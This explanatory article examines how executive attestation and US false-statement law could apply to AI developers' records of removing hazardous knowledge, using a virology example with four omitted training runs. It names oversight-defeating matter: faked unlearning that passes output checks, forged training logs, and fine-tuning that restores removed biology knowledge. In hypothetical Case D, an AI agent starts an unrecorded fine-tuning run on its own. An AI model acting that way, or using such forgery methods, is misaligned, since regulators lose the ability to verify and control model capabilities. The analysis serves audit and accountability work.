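# Executive attestation and false-statement liability for AI training disclosures

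## What would an executive sign, and what might the document leave out?

An executive attestation is a signed statement in which a named officer of an organisation vouches that a document is true or complete. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to sign such statements for their companies' periodic reports. Some writers now want AI developers to accept a comparable duty, which could apply to the record they give a regulator after removing dangerous or unlawful knowledge from an AI model.

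### Knowledge removal and its paperwork

Knowledge removal, which researchers call machine unlearning, means changing or retraining a trained model so that it no longer holds specified knowledge or the influence of specified data. Deleting a file from the training data does not achieve this, because what the model learned from it stays in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output. Demand for unlearning comes partly from privacy law, such as the European "right to be forgotten", and partly from the worry that models hold knowledge useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish these two goals. Removing the influence of particular records may need little change to the model, while removing a whole concept or capability may need changes spread widely through it.

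The surest removal method is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted data. For a large model that usually costs too much, so developers use approximate methods, such as training the finished model to predict the unwanted material badly or scrambling its internal representation of the subject. Each attempt is a training run, meaning any job that changes a model's weights, from full pretraining to a fine-tune (brief extra training on a small dataset). A removal project can therefore produce many runs, some of them failures. A careful developer keeps a run ledger, an internal log that lists every run with its time, data, starting weights and resulting weights. The removal documentation is the developer's record of the steps it took, written for a regulator or auditor.

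Documents matter more because most tests a regulator could run on the finished model look at its outputs, which are easy to fake. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked the removal of training images from image-recognition models in two ways. One method adjusted only the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer. The other left the model unchanged, intercepted queries about the images supposedly removed, and returned answers borrowed from images outside the training set. Both passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. The researchers then built a check that compares a model's internal activity before and after the supposed removal, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

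Internal checks of this kind could partly replace documents. The developer would still need to supply both the original and the changed model, and the checks would cover only those two models, not any later training.

### How little training undoes a removal

Later training matters because it can undo removal. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. After removal, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team then tampered with these models, chiefly by fine-tuning them. The most effective attack brought seven of the eight back to between 57% and 71%.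 The eighth reached only 36%, but it had already lost so much general ability that it often struggled to write fluently.

According to the paper's main text, the fine-tuning attacks used no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, though its appendix lists some runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. These runs are tiny compared with the pretraining behind such a model, so a log of only large jobs would omit them.

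Newer work has improved on these results without overturning them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best available methods within dozens of steps. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model with nothing held back. At about a billion parameters, a model needed 0.15 million tokens (word fragments) if medical documents had been filtered from its training data and a standard removal method applied afterwards. Suppressing the subject throughout pretraining raised the figure to 2.09 million, which is a large gain but still only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

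*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model meets a strict standard of information removal at release but recovers in one training step. Even a certificate of perfect removal at release therefore does not limit what further training can do.

Whether the removed knowledge returns depends heavily on the data in that run. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few samples related to the removed material restored the knowledge fully, while unrelated samples did not. The format of the samples can matter as well as their subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless training examples about different people or things brought the forgotten information back when they shared the removed material's format, whereas examples on the same topic in a different format did not.

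Other results are better for the defence. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retaught a model two of five removed topics, and after 1,000 steps the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. But in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the removed knowledge came back with every method tested once fine-tuning went on long enough.

So a regulator cannot tell from a run's size or purpose whether it restored anything. The regulator needs to know that the run took place, what data went into it and which weights came out. Leaving out a run can mislead the regulator even if the run was not used to produce the released model. If a team tries ten removal settings and reports only the one that passed its test, the result looks more convincing than it should, because that setting may have passed by luck or by fitting the test.

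### Why an auditor might look at the procedure

There is also a theoretical case for auditing the training process. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights cannot prove that its developer has removed a piece of data. Each training step updates the weights using the average of the corrections computed from a small batch of examples. Because only the average matters, a different batch can produce almost the same new weights. The same final model could therefore come from a dataset with or without a given record, and inspecting the weights would not show which one was used.

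A training log does not prove that a developer left out a forbidden record either. Suppose the developer files every intermediate set of weights together with the batch that produced it, and an auditor reruns each step and accepts it if the result falls within a small tolerance of the filed weights. A dishonest developer can keep the real weights and replace each batch that contains the forbidden record with one that does not, provided that training on the substitute from the same starting weights gives a result within the tolerance of the next weights in the log. Thudi and colleagues carried out such forgeries on standard models and datasets. They concluded that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny.

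Later research has weakened the forgery more than the conclusion drawn from it. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the small discrepancies that appear when someone honestly repeats a training step on ordinary hardware. The errors in forged logs were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who set the tolerance, ε, at the level of the honest discrepancies would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) showed mathematically that, under mild assumptions, the volume of data points that could serve as a forgery shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. A forger must therefore use very unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. Detection still depends heavily on the tolerance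 the auditor chooses. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of the field, describes forged logs that reliably pass at an ε of 0.001.

Others have tried to supply the scrutiny that Thudi and colleagues called for. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers a cryptographic proof that the developer ran the stated procedure, and is designed to resist forged batches. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) run a removal method many times, varying which data it must forget, and try to guess the choice from each resulting model. Successful guesses show that traces of the data remain. Methods with formal guarantees held up well, but common rules of thumb did badly. Such an audit can disprove a claim of removal but cannot prove one. It also tests the method in general, so it cannot establish what the developer did on a particular day.

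The argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge than for personal data. Whether a model was ever trained on somebody's medical file is a question about its history, but testers can directly probe whether it can explain how to culture a pathogen, including by fine-tuning it as Che and colleagues did. For dangerous knowledge, process documents therefore supplement tests rather than replace them.

The exchange over forged logs also concerns only entries that are in the log. An auditor can rerun a step that the developer has filed, but has nothing to rerun if the developer left a run out, unless the omission breaks the chain from one set of weights to the next. Omitting a failed attempt on a side branch, or a fine-tune that began after the last filed weights, doesn't break the chain. For these runs, the regulator depends on the developer's word that the list is complete.

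### The proposal

Under the proposal, a named officer, the signer, would personally attest that the removal documentation is complete, meaning that it lists every training run that belongs in it. The signer would also face criminal punishment for knowingly lying to the regulator or concealing facts from it, along the lines of 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general federal law on false statements to the US government. An omitted run is one that belongs in the documentation but is missing from it, whether by intent, judgement or ignorance. By attesting to documentation with an omitted run, the signer would be telling the regulator that no such run exists, rather than just leaving the run out of a filing.

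*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a 2026 preprint, makes the general case for AI disclosure as a whole. It points out that developers report on their own capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness for release without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation, and it compares these conditions to those that led to the accounting failures before 2002. Removal documentation is a narrower and perhaps easier target, because once the regulator has defined which runs count, a list of them is either complete or not.

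No law or regulator yet requires such an attestation for removal documentation. By August 2026, three US states had enacted laws on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of the most advanced models explain how they manage severe risks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Congress was still considering its own measures, including the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require large developers to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. As introduced in July, the bill counts later fine-tuning towards the amount of computing that brings a model under the law, but its framework provisions do not require an officer to sign for a list of later runs. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and licensed verifiers with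 access to the largest developers' records at any time. That access would help verifiers find omitted runs to the extent that the records contain them.

### An example: 40 runs, 36 in the filing

Suppose a developer has removed hazardous virology knowledge from a language model and must document the work for a regulator. Its scheduling software records every job that changes the model's weights in a run ledger, so the ledger does not rely on anyone's memory. The ledger holds 40 runs, all of which belong in the filing. Staff compile the filing by hand from project notes and list only 36 of them. The signer reads the filing, does not open the ledger, and attests that the filing is complete.

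In Case A, a product team fine-tuned the model after the removal to get better answers to biology questions. The team's own tests showed that the extra training restored the virology knowledge. The company released this version. The signer knew about the fine-tuning and told staff to keep it out of the filing.

Case B dates from early in the project. Engineers tried several removal settings one after another in a single job. All of them failed, and the team threw the resulting weights away. The engineer who compiled the filing and the signer both remembered the job but thought it too unimportant to list.

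In case C, a contractor used harmless data to fine-tune the model to answer in a fixed question-and-answer format. The contractor told a project manager, who did not pass it on, and the signer never heard about the work. Nobody has tested whether the fine-tuning restored any of the model's virology knowledge.

In Case D, an engineer asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to raise the model's score on a routine benchmark. The agent started a short fine-tuning run on its own initiative. The scheduling software logged the job under the agent's account, but no person recorded the run or knew about it.

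## What do Sarbanes-Oxley certifications make an officer promise?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after two major accounting scandals. The energy company Enron had collapsed the previous December after using off-the-books partnerships to hide its debts. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted recording about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. The chief executives who presided over these frauds said they had not known what the accounts contained. The Act made that defence harder to use by requiring signed statements.

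The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had required top executives to sign annual reports since 1980, and signers could already be liable for material misstatements. In 1998 it proposed that signers also certify that they had read the document and knew of nothing false or misleading in it, but more commenters opposed the idea than supported it. The SEC tried again in June 2002 with a draft rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). That month it also issued a separate, one-off order for sworn statements from the heads of large companies. Congress then passed the Act before the SEC had finalized the draft. In the final rule, issued that August under the same title, the SEC described certification as a new legal obligation for officers that left the standard of liability unchanged. The rule required officers to make specific statements, several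 of them about the company's internal systems rather than its accounts.

### The section 302 certification

Section 302 (15 U.S.C. 7241) directed the SEC to require a certification with every quarterly and annual report. The SEC did so through Rule 13a-14 and a parallel rule for other companies that file such reports. The chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign a separate certification. They may not change the wording at all, and may not have someone else sign for them under a power of attorney.

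In the first clause, the officer states that he or she has reviewed the report, and so cannot later claim not to have read it. The review need not be long, however. The SEC estimated that certification would add five hours of work per report.

In the second clause, the main promise about content, the officer states that, based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. A fact is material if it is capable of influencing the person or body that receives the statement. In securities law, that person is an investor, and the test is whether a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to see the fact as important. The words "based on my knowledge" are a knowledge qualifier, which limits an attestation to what the signer knows.

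The third clause, which has the same qualifier, states that the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects. The SEC reads this as a wider duty than following accounting rules, since a company can follow them all and still mislead investors. Officers must also consider whether the company chose suitable accounting policies and whether investors need further disclosure. Removal documentation could likewise answer every question on the regulator's form and still give a wrong idea of how the removal went.

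The fourth clause concerns the system behind the report, and it has no knowledge qualifier. The officers state that:

- they are responsible for the company's controls;
- they have designed those controls so that others in the company and its subsidiaries make material information known to them;
- they have evaluated how well the controls work; and
- the report contains their conclusions.

The Act referred here to "internal controls", a term that already had a narrower meaning in securities law, to do with financial reporting and control of assets. The SEC therefore coined "disclosure controls and procedures" for the processes that ensure a company records, processes and reports everything it must disclose, including non-financial facts, on time. A year later, the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) revised the clause to make clear that officers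 may have other people design the controls under their supervision. Rule 13a-15 requires companies to maintain these controls. The version in force in June 2026, *Controls and procedures* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires most US companies to evaluate them every quarter, with both officers taking part.

In the fifth clause, the officers state that they have told the company's auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls over financial reporting. They must also have reported any fraud, material or not, that involves managers or other employees with a significant role in those controls. Small frauds presumably count because fraud by someone who runs a control casts doubt on everything that control checks. The SEC expects an officer who learns of such a problem between evaluations to report it too. The Act's last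 clause requires the officers to say in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the date of their evaluation, so that readers know if the evaluation may be out of date.

### How close section 302 comes to completeness

The SEC describes the second clause as a statement about "material accuracy and completeness", but the clause covers a missing fact only if the officer knows about the omission and it makes something in the report misleading. The officer does not promise that the report contains every material fact, or even every item that the SEC's forms call for.

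The June draft would have had officers certify that an annual report contained all the information they knew of and believed to be important to a reasonable investor. This sounded more demanding, but the draft defined information as important only if the report would mislead investors without it. The SEC also explained that officers would not have to make separate inquiries about matters they did not know of, though reading the report critically might lead them to ask questions. So neither version would have required officers to vouch for facts that had never reached them.

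The effect is easy to see if the signer in the virology example uses the second clause word for word. Much depends on how the filing describes itself. If it carries the heading "All training runs", the four missing runs make the heading untrue. If it only describes 36 runs, a regulator has to show that the description misleads without the other four. The signer's knowledge matters as well:

- **Case A** breaks the promise on almost any reading, because the signer deliberately left out a fine-tune that had gone into the released model.
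- **Case B** depends on whether the failed attempts were material, a point on which the signer and the regulator may disagree.
- **Cases C and D** fall outside the promise, because the signer had never heard of either run.

The fourth clause of Section 302 comes closest to requiring completeness. A signer who doesn't know about a run can truthfully sign the second clause, but must also state in the fourth that there are controls designed to bring such information to the signer. These controls are meant to prevent failures like the project manager's silence in Case C. In Case D, no person knew about the run, but the scheduling software had logged it, so a routine comparison of the filing with the run ledger would have found it and the other three missing runs.

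According to the SEC, a company could also face action for failing to maintain adequate disclosure controls, even if that failure had not led to any flaw in its disclosures. A regulator with the same power over AI developers could act on a badly kept ledger without first finding an omitted run.

Still, the fourth clause covers the design and evaluation of the controls and does not guarantee a result. The SEC declined to prescribe particular procedures, and it reported in 2003 that its staff had generally accepted company statements that the controls provide only "reasonable assurance", provided that the officers say whether the controls are effective at that level. A certification would not be false just because a sensible system missed one training run.

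### Section 906 and its criminal penalties

Section 906, codified at 18 U.S.C. 1350, requires a second, shorter certification with its own criminal penalties. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* lists both levels of punishment. The table compares sections 302 and 906.

| | Section 302 certification | Section 906 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive and finance chief, separately | The same two officers, who may sign one joint statement |
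| What they state | To their knowledge, the report is not misleading and its financial information is fair; they are responsible for controls and have reported weaknesses and fraud | The report "fully complies" with the securities law on periodic reports and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects |
| Mental state for punishment | Depends on the law that the SEC, investors or prosecutors use | Knowing that the report does not meet the requirements; for the higher penalty, also certifying "willfully" |
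| Maximum penalty | None of its own; a false certification can lead to SEC action, fraud suits or charges under other criminal laws | Knowing: 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Willful: 20 years and $5 million |

In a section 302 certification, officers vouch for the report's content only based on their knowledge, so an officer who is honestly unaware of a misstatement has still made a true statement about that content. The section 906 wording has no such qualifier. An officer who signs it without knowing of a defect has certified something false but has not committed the crime, because the penalties apply only to those who know that the report falls short.

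The promise of full compliance also comes closer to promising that the report is complete than anything section 302 requires officers to say about a report's content. A report that lacks a required item does not fully comply, whether or not the gap misleads anyone. *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions*, an early article in Business Crimes Bulletin by three Kirkland & Ellis lawyers, pointed out that the words "in all material respects" limit the statement about the company's finances but not the statement about compliance. Read literally, section 906 could send an officer to prison for certifying a report that he or she knew contained a minor technical breach.

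The lawyers concluded that the securities provisions to which section 906 refers contain no general materiality limit, only thresholds for particular items, such as a $60,000 minimum for disclosing transactions with related parties. They still doubted that courts would accept the literal reading when the penalties were so heavy, and they thought prosecutors unlikely to spend resources on such a case. That prediction seems sensible, but it relies on the restraint of prosecutors and judges rather than on the text. The lawyers thought that only official guidelines or a court ruling could remove the doubt.

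In a letter of December 2002, the Justice Department told Senator Joseph Biden, whom it called the primary author of section 906, that it was still discussing the certification's scope with the SEC. Biden reprinted the letter in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*. The Kirkland & Ellis lawyers had noticed that section 906 seemed to contain no penalty for an officer who simply failed to certify, but the department wrote that it could prosecute a willful failure under the general criminal provision of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main law on company reporting.

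For training records, the dispute about trivial breaches corresponds to Case B. If a regulator's rules required a list of every run, a signer who promised full compliance would be vouching that the list included failed attempts too. A signer who remembered those attempts could not make the statement true by considering them unimportant. The drawback is that the same promise would cover a forgotten test job that changed nothing of interest, although a signer who did not know of the job would have committed no crime.

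Lawyers also had trouble telling the two levels of punishment apart. The Supreme Court has read "knowingly" in some other criminal statutes to mean that the defendant knew the relevant facts, and "willfully" to mean that the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful. Under section 906, even the lesser offence requires an officer to know that the report fails to meet legal requirements, so "willfully" adds little. Gerald Walpin, in *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*, expected that evidence sufficient for the lower level would usually support the higher one too. Prosecutors could then offer the 10-year maximum to defendants who cooperated or pleaded guilty, and seek the 20-year maximum against those who went to trial.

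There was also disagreement about which documents section 906 covers. In April 2003 Biden argued that it applied to any financial statement that a public company files and investors rely on, including those in the "current reports" that companies file between quarterly reports when something important happens. The SEC applied its new filing requirement only to periodic reports, and worried that a wider reading could discourage companies from disclosing information. The section 302 certification also excludes current reports, although disclosure controls must cover them. If AI developers' attestations were likewise periodic, a developer could fine-tune a model the day after filing, and nobody would have to vouch for the new run until the next filing.

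### Chains of sub-certification

A chief executive cannot personally check the accounts of a company with hundreds of offices. Many companies therefore asked subordinates to sign first, in statements called sub-certifications, on which the certifying officer relies. The head of a business unit might confirm in writing that the unit's figures are accurate and that he or she has reported every known problem. A divisional head who has collected several of these then signs a similar statement for the finance chief. Business Crimes Bulletin listed sub-certifications among the practices that companies had already adopted, along with disclosure committees, which the SEC had recommended, and separate certifications from the people who drafted the report. A disclosure committee decides which facts are material enough to disclose, and its members might include the controller, the general counsel and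 the chief risk officer.

Sub-certifications can increase what the signer knows, because people close to the facts must answer a direct question and take a greater risk if they withhold bad news. In Case C, a project manager asked to list all fine-tuning by contractors would have had to either report the run or sign a false statement. The wording of the question matters, however. In Case B, an engineer asked to report all "significant" runs could honestly leave out the failed attempts. And if each person certifies only what he or she knows, the signer will not learn about a run that nobody has noticed. In Case D, no employee could have reported the AI agent's run without first looking at the ledger.

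Sub-certifications can also help or hurt the certifying officer's legal position. An officer accused of knowingly certifying a false report can produce a file of clean sub-certifications as evidence of an honest belief that the report was sound. This defence is valuable because prosecutors must prove knowledge, and a company might be tempted to collect signatures mainly to build it. But if a manager noted a problem on one of the forms, the file helps show that the officer had been warned.

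The paperwork also does not protect an officer who uses it to avoid learning about problems. Business Crimes Bulletin noted that courts had treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge under other criminal statutes. It quoted Biden telling the Senate that section 906 would not punish mistakes or "even sloppiness", but that executives should "watch your books and not bury your heads in the sand". The lawyers also warned that even extensive procedures could lead to liability if they were designed not to bring material problems to the two officers' attention, or foreseeably failed to do so. A signer who designed the forms so that no one had to mention later fine-tuning would therefore be in a weaker position than one who asked about it on the forms and received a false answer.

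## When would leaving out a training run be a crime?

Section 906 applies only to reports that companies file with the SEC, so a signer who lied about training runs would face more general laws. The main federal one is 18 U.S.C. 1001. It covers matters within the federal government's jurisdiction and punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", makes a materially false statement, or uses a document knowing that it contains one. The maximum prison term is normally five years, compared with 10 or 20 years under section 906.

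### What prosecutors must prove

Section 1001 covers almost any kind of statement. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual*, a guide for federal prosecutors, the statement can be spoken or written and need not be under oath, and one witness's testimony can be enough to prove it false. The section applies even if no law required the statement. A developer could therefore commit the offence today by volunteering false removal documentation to a federal agency.

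The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the body that received it. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a case about false statements on federal housing loan forms, the Supreme Court held that the jury, not the judge, must decide whether a statement meets that test. A signer's view that a run was trivial therefore doesn't determine whether leaving it out was material, and prosecutors don't have to show that the omission actually influenced the regulator.

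Prosecutors do have to show that there was a decision the false statement could have influenced. Franklin Tao, a University of Kansas professor with federal research funding, hid his relationship with a Chinese university from his employer. He faced ten federal charges and ended up with one conviction, under section 1001. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, reversed it because prosecutors had not shown that his false statement could have affected any decision his funding agencies were then making. Prosecutors might face the same difficulty with removal documentation that a regulator only stores. If the regulator uses the documentation to decide whether a developer may release a model, materiality is much easier to prove.

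"Knowingly and willfully" has its usual meaning here, though the person need not have known which law the statement broke. The Justice Department has accepted this reading of "willfully" since 2014. Federal jurisdiction is usually the easiest element to establish. Courts read "jurisdiction" broadly, and according to the Department's manual, a statutory basis for an agency's request for information is enough.

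### When silence is an offence

Leaving something out is usually punishable only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. The leading case concerns David Safavian, chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002 he asked the agency's ethics lawyers whether he could accept free air travel from the lobbyist Jack Abramoff for a golf trip to Scotland. He didn't mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two GSA properties. A jury convicted him under section 1001 of concealing that help from the ethics lawyers and from an investigator who later looked into the trip.

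In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit threw out the concealment convictions. Prosecutors had relied on general ethical principles for government employees and argued that anyone who starts answering officials must tell them every relevant fact. The court rejected both arguments because people need fair warning of what is criminal, so a duty to disclose must come from a specific requirement to disclose specific information. The court added in a footnote that the concealment must involve a trick, scheme or device, so merely failing to mention something is not enough.

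*Safavian* interprets section 1001 itself, so it is directly relevant to removal documentation. The duty to disclose can come from a statute, a regulation or a government form. A form that required developers to list every training run since the removal began would create such a duty. A request to "describe the removal work", or a general duty to be transparent, probably would not.

Securities law draws the line differently. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC rule against false and misleading statements. The company stored heavy fuel oil and had told investors nothing about a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Its share price fell 41% after it announced a drop in business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is an accurate statement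 that leaves out a critical qualification. A pure omission is silence that doesn't make anything the company did say misleading. Investors have no claim under this rule for a pure omission, even if another SEC rule required the company to speak.

*Macquarie* was a civil case and does not control section 1001, which has its own concealment clause. It is useful here mainly as a guide to drafting. The Supreme Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which creates liability when a company leaves a required material fact out of the document it files before selling securities. A law on removal documentation could copy that wording to penalise leaving out a training run, whatever the rest of the filing said.

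### True answers that mislead

A developer might also list 36 runs accurately and let the regulator assume there were no others. The film producer Samuel Bronston did something similar at a bankruptcy hearing. When a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but he didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

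*Bronston* interpreted the perjury statute, but appeals courts have extended its defence of literal truth to section 1001. They apply it narrowly, only to answers that are undisputedly true, and it fails if the question was ambiguous and the answer was false on one reading of it. The defence may also fit filings badly, because the Supreme Court remarked in *Bronston* that the law on fraud is stricter about misleading selections of true facts. In fraud cases, it reasoned, the speaker usually chooses and arranges those facts. A developer writing its own filing is in much the same position, and no lawyer is there to ask a follow-up question.

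Even so, the Supreme Court has recently read another false-statement law strictly. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), all nine justices agreed that 18 U.S.C. 1014, which covers false statements meant to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and various lenders, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then another $109,000 in two later loans. After the bank failed, a firm collecting the debt for the corporation billed him for the total with interest. He disputed the bill, saying that he had borrowed $110,000. The lower courts upheld his conviction because the statement was at least misleading. The justices sent the case back for a decision on whether it was false in context.

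The law firm Cadwalader, in *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability*, expects the ruling to affect similar criminal statutes. Section 1001 is an obvious candidate, but it gives prosecutors more grounds for a charge. It covers "fictitious" and "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones, and it has the concealment clause, which section 1014 lacks.

Context may limit the ruling more than the wording does. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito imagined a mother who finds an empty plate and asks her daughter whether she ate all the cookies. The girl has eaten twelve and answers, "I ate three." That is literally true, but in answer to her mother's question it means she ate only three, which is false. By the same reasoning, listing 36 entries under the instruction "list every training run" amounts to a false statement that there were only 36. The same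 entries under "describe your removal work" may be only misleading.

### What "this list is complete" adds

Now suppose the filing ends with "this list is complete". The ledger has 40 runs and the filing lists 36, so that statement is false even if every entry is accurate. Prosecutors can charge a false statement instead of concealment, so they no longer have to prove a duty to disclose or a trick, scheme or device. *Bronston* and *Thompson* no longer help the signer either, because both concern statements that may be literally true.

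The extra sentence matters most if the regulator's instructions were vague. If the form already required a list of every run, a prosecutor could argue that the shorter list was false in context, and the attestation mainly removes the need for that argument.

The one remaining defence is that the signer meant something else by the words. Safavian had also told officials that Abramoff had no business with the GSA. At his trial he said that contracting professionals describe someone as having business with an agency only if that person holds a contract, and Abramoff did not. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial on those charges because the judge had stopped an expert from confirming this usage to the jury. If Safavian really meant that, he had not knowingly lied. A second jury still convicted him on most counts, and the court upheld the result in 2011. A signer could similarly claim that engineers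 use "training run" only for jobs that produce a candidate for release. That would be hard to believe if the form defined a run as any job that changes the model's weights.

### Perjury and falsified records

A regulator could require a sworn attestation. Under 18 U.S.C. 1621, a person commits perjury by willfully stating under oath any material matter that he or she "does not believe to be true". The signer would not need to appear before an official, because 28 U.S.C. 1746 allows a signed declaration "under penalty of perjury" to replace the oath. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains that prosecutors can bring charges over such a declaration even if no law required the person to swear to it.

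Having the signer swear to a disclosure gives prosecutors little that they don't already have under section 1001. Perjury under section 1621 carries the same five-year maximum sentence and is harder to prove, because the uncorroborated word of one witness is generally not enough. An oath may still make a signer take more care.

The heavier penalty comes from 18 U.S.C. 1519, which Congress enacted as part of Sarbanes-Oxley. It carries up to 20 years in prison for knowingly falsifying or concealing any record or document with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation or the "proper administration" of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The statute does not mention materiality. It also covers the company's internal files, so an employee who deleted a job from the run ledger to mislead a federal regulator could be guilty even if the company never filed the ledger.

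The closest precedent for an omitted run is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Saffarinia* (2024), because it concerned items missing from a mandatory list. Eghbal Saffarinia was a senior official in the inspector general's office of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, where he oversaw computer contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Like other senior officials, he had to declare most debts over $10,000 on a yearly form. Three years in a row, he omitted an $80,000 loan from a friend whose company had won work from his office. In one of those years, he also omitted a $90,000 loan from a neighbour.

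Prosecutors charged these omissions as concealment and false statements under section 1001, and as falsification of records under section 1519. A jury convicted the defendant on all seven counts, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. On appeal, he argued that section 1519 covers formal investigations, not the routine review of a form. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It found no such limit in the text and cited a Senate report showing that Congress had meant to avoid one. On that view, an ordinary compliance review of removal documentation would be enough for section 1519 to apply.

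Other courts may not follow this reading. The judges supported it by quoting their court's earlier decision in *Fischer*, which read another obstruction offence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act broadly. Six weeks later the Supreme Court set that decision aside and read the offence more narrowly. The two provisions are worded differently, so *Saffarinia* still stands, but its approach to the text now looks less secure. In *Saffarinia v. United States*, the libertarian Cato Institute objected to the broad reading and described its effect on plea bargaining. Prosecutors had considered dropping the section 1519 charges if Saffarinia pleaded guilty under section 1001, for which federal guidelines would probably have recommended zero to six months in prison. Someone accused of omitting a training run could face the same choice.

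### What the signer has to know

These offences all depend on the signer's state of mind, which prosecutors can prove with circumstantial evidence, since they rarely have a confession. Safavian told an investigator that the $3,100 he had paid Abramoff covered his full share of the golf trip. Nobody could show that he had seen the bills, but the D.C. Circuit held that jurors could infer from the hotels, dinners and rounds of golf that he knew the sum was too low. They did not have to find that he knew by how much. A signer who knew that some runs were missing could likewise be guilty without knowing which ones or how many.

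The standard test for deliberate ignorance, or willful blindness, comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case in which the Supreme Court borrowed from criminal law. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that the design was a copy. The Court said that a person must believe it is highly probable that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. Criminal courts now use the same test.

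An officer who never opens the run ledger is careless, not willfully blind. That changes if engineers warn that the filing omits several jobs and the officer tells them not to check it against the ledger.

Legal advice, like clean sub-certifications, can be evidence of honest belief. A signer who tells a lawyer all the relevant facts, and follows in good faith the advice that some runs can be left out, has probably not acted willfully. Advice based on incomplete facts is weak evidence, as it was for the company that hid the copying from its lawyer. Saffarinia argued that he had made an honest mistake, which is hard to reconcile with his leaving out the same loan three years in a row.

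### Four missing runs, two wordings

In the virology example, suppose a federal regulator uses the filing to decide whether the company may release the model, and its rules require the company to list all 40 runs. The signer might attest that "based on my knowledge, this list includes every run that the rules require", or might sign the same sentence without "based on my knowledge".

| Omitted run | With the knowledge qualifier | Without it | Crime by the signer? |
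|---|---|---|---|
| A: fine-tune that restored the knowledge, deliberately hidden | False | False | Almost certainly |
| B: failed attempts, left out as unimportant | False if the signer knew that failed attempts counted | False | Only if the signer knew that they counted |
| C: contractor's fine-tune that the signer never heard about | True | False | No |
| D: AI agent's run that no person knew about | True | False | No |

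The conduct in Case A violates section 1001 under either wording, and it would be perjury if the statement was sworn. The order to keep the fine-tune out of the filing is strong evidence of the intent to influence the regulator that section 1519 requires. Materiality is easy to show, because the run restored the knowledge that the company said it had removed. Even without an attestation, the rules created a duty to disclose the run, and a jury might well see the order to staff as a scheme to conceal it. The attestation makes the case easier to prove but does not turn lawful conduct into a crime.

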